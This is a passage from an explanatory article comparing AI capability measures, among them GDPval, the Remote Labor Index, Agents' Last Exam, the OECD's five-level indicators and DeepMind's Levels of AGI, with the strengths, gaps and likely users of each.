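The choice of tasks probably matters at least as much. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit language models. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, video and 3D modelling, where an agent has to look at its own work and notice mistakes. The result below 1% comes only from the tier that *Agents' Last Exam* classifies as hardest, so it can't be compared with an average over all tasks.

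None of these tests is a random sample of paid work. GDPval comes closest to having a plan for one, since it uses economic statistics to choose its occupations. But it fully describes each task at the start, while workers often have to find out what their client or manager wants. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to 1,016 occupations, which offers a way to check a benchmark's coverage. It recommends that designers consider which fields and skills their benchmarks cover, how realistic and complex the tasks are, and whether the marking shows where an agent failed.

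*Agents' Last Exam* argues that AI has had little economic effect in many professions despite high benchmark scores, and that this is largely a problem of evaluation. Better tests would help companies see which work they can hand over to AI. But a company may also keep people on a job because the law requires a responsible person, or because reorganising the work costs more than it saves. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark overstates ability. A trial on a company's own work gives more direct evidence. In one such trial, Hong found that six models all fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

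### The OECD's five levels

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 to help policymakers compare AI with human abilities. The nine indicators cover mental abilities such as language, memory and creativity; social skills; and abilities that robots need, such as vision and manipulation (handling objects). Each indicator has five levels. According to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, level 1 means very basic functions and level 5 means full human capacity. The levels between run from narrow, specialised systems to more general ones.

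The levels are ordered by how difficult skills are for AI, not by when schools teach them. The OECD's experts placed the language systems of the time at level 3. These systems reliably understood and produced meaning in many languages and in text, speech and images, but had trouble with careful reasoning and made things up. The experts placed robots at level 2 for manipulation because the robots could handle objects of various shapes and some soft materials, but only in controlled surroundings without much clutter.

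Experts assign a level by comparing evidence about AI systems with the written description of each level. Benchmarks supply some of that evidence, but the OECD acknowledges that the advanced levels often lack good ones, so experts rely more on judgement there. A description can also combine several abilities. A robot that folds towels perfectly but drops anything wet may meet part of a higher level and fail part of a lower one, so two careful experts could rate it differently.

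The OECD had 32 experts write the technical chapters and another 25 review them, but measuring agreement would require experts to rate the same systems separately, and a correction for chance. The correction matters because all nine ratings in 2025 were either 2 or 3. Two raters who used those levels in the same proportions but chose at random would agree about half the time. Two experts who agreed on six of the nine indicators, or 67%, would therefore be only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

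The first ratings are now well out of date for language and problem solving. OECD (2026) maps the scales to occupations, and Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes the resulting AI Capability Gap Index, which compares AI's levels with those each occupation requires. Comparing each ability separately is more useful than applying a single label, because a job may need a high level of language but little manipulation. However, an error of one level in rating an ability would affect the results for every occupation that needs it. The OECD also notes that the real effects on jobs will depend on adoption, regulation and how companies organise work.

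### Percentiles of skilled adults

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined levels by rank in *Levels of AGI* (2023). Above "No AI", the levels are these:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
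| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system receives one level for narrow tasks and another for general ability. The program Stockfish, for example, is superhuman at chess but has no general ability. Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "emerging" for general ability, although it was "competent" at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

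These definitions can't yet be applied strictly, although they look more exact than the OECD's, because nobody has collected the scores they require from skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues assigned their examples to levels by judgement and left the benchmark for later work, so there is no test for measuring how far independent raters agree.

A model's general level also depends on how raters combine tasks. Suppose a model is at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the 20th on the rest. It is a virtuoso if it only has to reach a level's percentile on most tasks, but it isn't even competent if it has to do so on nine tasks in ten. Adding tasks the model does badly on could lower its level under the first rule too, so raters would have to agree on the list of tasks before they could agree on the level.

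### Uses and gaps of each measure

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Progress on well-specified software and research tasks | Work that needs judgement, vision or knowledge of a project | Researchers and policymakers who follow the pace of progress |
| Anthropic's horizons from real use | What people and Claude achieve together on tasks they chose | Tasks people don't bring, and what Claude can do alone | Companies planning for staff to work with AI |
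| GDPval | How single pieces of office work compare with an expert's | Finding out what a client wants, and finishing a whole project | Managers whose staff will review the output |
| Remote Labor Index | Whether a client would accept a whole freelance project | Useful partial work, and jobs unlike freelance projects | Clients and freelancers considering full automation |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional workflows with checkable results | Physical work, and results that need a judge's opinion | Developers looking for what agents can't yet do |
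| OECD indicators | Broad strengths and weaknesses, including physical ones | Small improvements, and changes since the last rating | Governments planning for education and employment |
| Levels of AGI | Rank among people who have the relevant skill | An agreed list of tasks and the human scores to rank against | Researchers and policymakers who need shared definitions |
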